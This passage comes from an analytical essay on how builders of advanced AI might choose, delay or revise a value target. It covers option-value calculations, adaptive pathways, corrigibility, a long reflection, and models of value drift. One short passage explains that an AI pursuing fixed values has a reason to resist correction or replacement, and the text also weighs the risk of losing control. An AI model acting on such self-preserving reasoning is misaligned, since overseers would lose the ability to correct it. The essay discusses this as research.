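These participants were judging what would be fair to groups of people, and many may have disliked leaving one group with almost nothing. Their judgments are a good reason to consider Nash's rule for negotiations between communities, but weaker support for applying it to a builder's own moral doubts, because a moral view is not wronged when it gets a poor deal. An imagined bargain also doesn't give the builder anyone else's consent, since the people who hold views B and C might reject terms that their imaginary representatives accepted.

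## Deciding how much to settle now

The decision rules so far treat the value target as a single, permanent choice. But builders may be able to wait, or to choose a target they can replace later. Economists call the benefit of keeping such possibilities open *option value*.

### Waiting as an option

With equal credence in each of the four moral views, the best target to build today is the hybrid, which averages 59.5. If the builders could first find out which view is correct, they would choose Unified under view A or D, Federated under B and Individualist under C, for an average of (100 + 85 + 95 + 30) / 4 = 77.5. Finding out before building would therefore raise the average by 18 points.

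Let *q* be the chance that the builders learn the answer while they wait, and *z* the chance that they lose control of the technology in the meantime, which scores 0. Suppose the delay itself costs 2 points, perhaps because people die of diseases that AI could have cured. Waiting is then worth

(1 − *z*)(59.5 + 18*q*) − 2.

Bold figures are higher than the 59.5 from building the hybrid at once:

| Chance of learning | No chance of losing control | 5% | 10% | 20% |
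|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| 0.5 | **66.5** | **63.1** | **59.7** | 52.8 |
| 0.9 | **73.7** | **69.9** | **66.1** | 58.6 |

Learning is useful only if it could change the choice. Suppose years of study would raise the credence in one view to 0.4 and lower the others to 0.2. The hybrid would still have the highest average, whichever view gained credence, so the study would be worth nothing. But builders could use the time to design better targets. If the target from section 5 that scores 90 under view D were available, full knowledge would be worth 33 points. With an even chance of gaining that knowledge, waiting would be worthwhile if the chance of losing control were at most 19%, compared with 10% without that target.

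A reversible choice may be better than waiting. If the builders adopt the hybrid now, with an even chance of learning the answer and a chance *p* of still being able to replace the hybrid, the expected value is 59.5 + 9*p*. That is better than waiting with a 5% chance of losing control if *p* is more than about 0.4, assuming the hybrid itself carries no risk of losing control.

The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence about facts cannot lower a rational person's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for people who refine their values before they choose. In bargaining, too, such refinement can be expected to leave every party better off. These results support thinking before acting, but builders usually lose something by waiting.

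### Rejecting good targets or accepting bad ones

Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues for caution by comparing two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is an alignment method that researchers expect to work but that fails, while a *false negative* is one that they reject although it would have worked. Worley expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, to end in either great success or catastrophe. A false positive is therefore the worse mistake, because it could lead to catastrophe, while a false negative would cause some delay.

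Worley applies this to the question of whether moral facts exist. Since nobody can settle it reliably, designers should make the assumption that would do the least damage if wrong. Suppose there are no moral facts, but an AI is convinced that the Golden Rule is one. Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie. Both could have what they want. But the AI might reason that Alice wants other people to go without cake, so by the Golden Rule she must want to go without it too. It would reason the same way about Bob and pie, and neither would get dessert.

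An AI that wrongly denied moral facts would do less damage, because it could still learn some of them indirectly from people's values. Worley prefers an AI that leaves the question open, since it could look for moral facts without assuming they exist. This argument counts against a unified target that assumes view A. It helps less with disagreements between people. Worley's AI would settle those using norms that everyone shares, such as fairness, but people may share no norm that decides the hardest cases.

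The argument for caution also depends on there being little middle ground between success and catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reject this in *Beyond existential risk*, arguing that people can also change the long-run future substantially by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent. If they are right, rejecting a fairly good target could be a serious mistake, especially if a rival then builds AI with a worse one.

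### Adaptive pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* is a planning method that Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues developed in the Netherlands, mainly for water management. Planners choose a first step and work out which later steps it leaves open. They also decide in advance what to monitor (*signposts*) and which readings will make them change course (*triggers*). Planners use robust decision making to find a plan's weaknesses before adopting it, while this method also prepares them for weaknesses that appear later.

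Suppose a town's dike will protect it until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. If a replacement takes twenty years to build and the sea could rise by 20 centimetres in that time, the trigger for starting work has to be a rise of 30 centimetres. The town must also keep land free for the new dike, or it will have nowhere to build when the trigger is reached.

The same method could work for value targets. The signposts and triggers below are illustrations:

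| Target | First step | Signpost | Trigger | Change of course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unified** | Use the combined values only for a few universal protections | How well the results agree when separate teams combine people's values in different ways | One team's result permits something that another's forbids as an atrocity | Keep only the rules on which all the results agree |
| **Federated** | Let communities set the values of AI for their internal affairs, but keep existing courts | The share of people wanting to leave a community who manage it within a year | The share falls below 80% | Guarantee a right to leave and pay for moving |
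| **Individualist** | Give each person a small domain and hold most resources in reserve | The largest share that one person and their copies own | Someone owns 1,000 times an equal share | Suspend transfers and divide part of the reserve equally |
| **Hybrid** | Enforce a short list of protections under a ten-year mandate | Rulings that extend the protections to new matters | A ruling covers something that most communities had voted to leave out | Return the matter to the communities and let them vote on the mandate |

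None of these signposts would reveal much about view D, because the beings it concerns may be unable to complain. Inspectors would have to look for suffering directly, and there is no agreed test for it in digital minds.

Triggers can also apply to AI development as a whole. Under one proposal, a panel of experts would use technical benchmarks, investment and economic data to judge when an *intelligence explosion* (a rapid acceleration in AI progress) had begun. The United States would then pause frontier AI development for a month and hold a convention on how to govern what came next. A month is short, but the countries involved could extend it, and by then they would have better AI to advise them.

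A trigger is useful only if people can still change the AI when the trigger occurs. An AI that pursues a fixed set of values has a reason to resist change, because a replacement would probably do less for those values. This is one argument for giving the AI a different kind of target at first.

### Interim targets

#### Obedience and correction

An *instruction-following* AI does what its users tell it to do, while a *corrigible* AI lets certain people correct, retrain or shut it down. A corrigible AI might not follow every instruction. For example, it might refuse a harmful order but still accept being switched off. An error in a corrigible AI's values need not be permanent, as long as the people in charge notice the error and the AI still accepts correction.

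Neither kind of AI would choose a value target for its owners. If they asked it which target to build, it would need some standard for answering, and choosing that standard would raise the original problem again. It could still help by finding flaws in proposals, much as Cederborg did with coherent extrapolated volition.

#### A period of reflection

A second possibility is to make the world safe first and settle its values later. William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a *long reflection*, a stable period without serious danger in which people would work out what kind of future to aim for. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), by MacAskill, treats this as one version of a *viatopia*, a society on course for an excellent future even though its members don't yet know what that future is. MacAskill compares such a society to a teenager who has no career in mind but knows that a good education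 will keep many careers open.

The provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid wars, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. Supporters of views A, B and C could all want most of these, but they might disagree about how long the period of reflection should last and what people may do during it. For example, factory farming would continue through a century of reflection unless someone had already decided to stop it.

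#### Reflection as the permanent target

The builders could also choose a procedure for improving values as the target, such as coherent extrapolated volition. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, argues that a good procedure is probably easier to hit than a good set of values. A somewhat mistaken way of reasoning about morality may correct itself, while an AI with somewhat mistaken values will probably try to keep them. However, some procedures make their own mistakes hard to correct. For example, a procedure that consulted only members of an established church might never lead to the conclusion that other people should be consulted too.

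MacAskill doubts that companies will build AI that is unsure about morality and motivated to find out what is good. They want predictable products that avoid controversy, and such an AI might be harder to control.

The public may be more open to the idea. A survey of 1,000 people in the United States, designed before the release of ChatGPT, asked about three imaginary systems: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. All three were extremely capable, and the assistant and the adviser were also "extremely wise". Participants judged five ways to set each system's instructions, and said both how an AI should work and how far they would trust it:

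- The company that made it decides.
- The AI asks a wide range of people what they prefer.
- The users' own values decide.
- The AI does what its users would do after thinking for a very long time.
- The AI considers many possible outcomes and takes the action it believes is best for society.

The last option did best across the three systems. Leaving the decision to the company did very poorly, especially when people were asked about trust. Following the users' values was popular for every system except the government adviser, so people's support for individual choice depended on who else would bear the consequences.

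This is encouraging for reflection procedures, but the wording of the most popular option makes them sound better than they might turn out to be. Few people object to pursuing the best outcome for society until they learn that someone else's idea of it has been chosen. The survey had no question about what participants would think if the AI reached a conclusion they found repugnant.

### Fixed values in a changing society

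Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled what happens when everyone has a personal AI and social conditions keep changing. Each person's values are a point *V*, the AI's picture of those values is *M*, and the values that would suit current conditions best are *E*. Leaving aside the influence of other people and random exploration, these change as follows:

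*V*′ = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

*M*′ = λ(*V* − *M*)

The AI pulls people towards its picture of their past values with strength α, while experience pulls them towards *E* with strength *w*. The AI updates its picture at rate λ. If conditions change at a steady speed, people end up behind by

(1 + α/λ) / *w*

steps. With the paper's standard value of 0.05 for *w*, someone without AI influence is 20 steps behind. If α and λ are both 0.1, the lag is 40 steps, and if α is 0.5 it is 120. An AI that learned five times as fast would bring the lag back to 40.

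Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, extreme change in conditions. People under weak AI influence soon adapted, but those under strong influence remained far from the new *E*. They kept using their AI heavily because it still agreed with them. This would be a problem for adaptive pathways, since a signpost that measured user satisfaction would show nothing wrong.

If institutions also follow people's values, society as a whole changes more slowly. When institutions respond to people as quickly as people respond to conditions, *E* changes at half the speed it otherwise would, even without AI. If α equals λ, the speed falls to a third.

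In the model, values fixed by a developer instead pull everyone towards one point. Suppose two groups never meet, their local conditions favour values of +1 and −1, and the developer's values are at 0. If the developer's values pull as strongly as experience does, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5. Half the difference between them disappears, which would be a loss under view B.

The model is a reason to let personal AI update quickly and to be wary of fixed values, but it assumes that moving towards *E* is an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes false, as when a society turns against human rights. An AI that held people to their earlier values might then protect them. The simulations also give everyone an AI with the same properties and assume that people's values respond to influence in a simple linear way. Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the AI's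 influence on someone whose values no longer suit the conditions. To do that, a developer would have to judge which values suit the conditions, and moral views differ on that question.

### What developers do in late 2026

Leading AI companies write rules for their models and let customers adjust some of the models' behaviour. Anthropic published a revised constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. According to Tomašev and colleagues, such documents combine broad objectives, prohibitions and ways to resolve conflicts between them. Anthropic explains in its constitution that rules are predictable but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw, while judgement can adapt. It also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current stage of AI development.

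Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has announced a team to build controllable systems that stay subordinate to people and serve their interests. Microsoft AI calls this work towards superintelligence "humanist", and Suleyman says superintelligence should not be unbounded.

The companies mix the interim targets and add some of their own values. Users can choose a tone or a role for a personalised chatbot, but the company sets the limits on those choices and decides who may correct the model. This is close to the arrangement that did worst in the survey. It is tolerable while people can switch to another company's product, but much less so if one company's AI becomes far more powerful than everyone else's.

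### The case against delay

Putting off the choice of a value target leaves power with whoever controls the AI in the meantime. Forethought points out that the governing board of a project to build superintelligence would probably settle what the AI's written rules mean where they were unclear, and could decide whether to change them. If the AI were powerful enough, the project could turn into something like a world government without anyone planning it. A corrigible AI would make this easier, since it would accept correction from a dictator as readily as from a parliament.

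MacAskill proposes making new laws and institutions explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should expire after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But an expiry date works only if someone can enforce it, and with superintelligent AI, that could mean taking the AI away from a member, which Intelsat never had to do.

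Sharing control makes a permanent takeover less likely, but it can also shorten the delay. Suppose an interim AI acts only when five governments agree, and all five support the hybrid. If a party that opposes the hybrid is about to win an election in one of the countries, the governments have a reason to launch it before anyone has finished checking it for flaws.

Competition puts similar pressure on countries. If either the United States or China slows down, the other could go faster. Forethought is moderately hopeful because neither government would welcome an economy that doubled every six months, and each would probably find out if the other sped up. They could then respond to each other over time instead of gambling on a single decision. But software progress would be harder to limit than the construction of power stations or chip factories, because it leaves fewer visible signs.

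Some good agreements are possible only before people know how things will turn out. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) compares them to insurance, which nobody can buy for a house that lightning has already struck. Suppose two countries have equal chances of gaining control of all future resources, and each values a fraction of those resources at the square root of that fraction. The gamble is worth 0.5 to each, while a guaranteed half is worth about 0.71, so both should agree now to split the resources equally. Once one country has won, it has nothing to gain from the deal.

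People could make similar deals about moral views. Supporters of a view who care about having resources mainly if that view is correct could accept less influence if it is wrong in return for more if it is correct. An AI that both sides trusted would decide which view had turned out to be correct, but the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as evidence for a moral view.

People might commit themselves to enormous decisions before they understand them. finm therefore suggests limiting how much of their future resources they can stake, requiring them to show that they understand the terms, and cancelling deals that were clearly misconceived from the start. In a comment on the post, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes fixing only the general principles of an exchange and trusting wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. That would leave more room for learning, but the losing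 side would need some assurance that the winner would not choose the interpreters.
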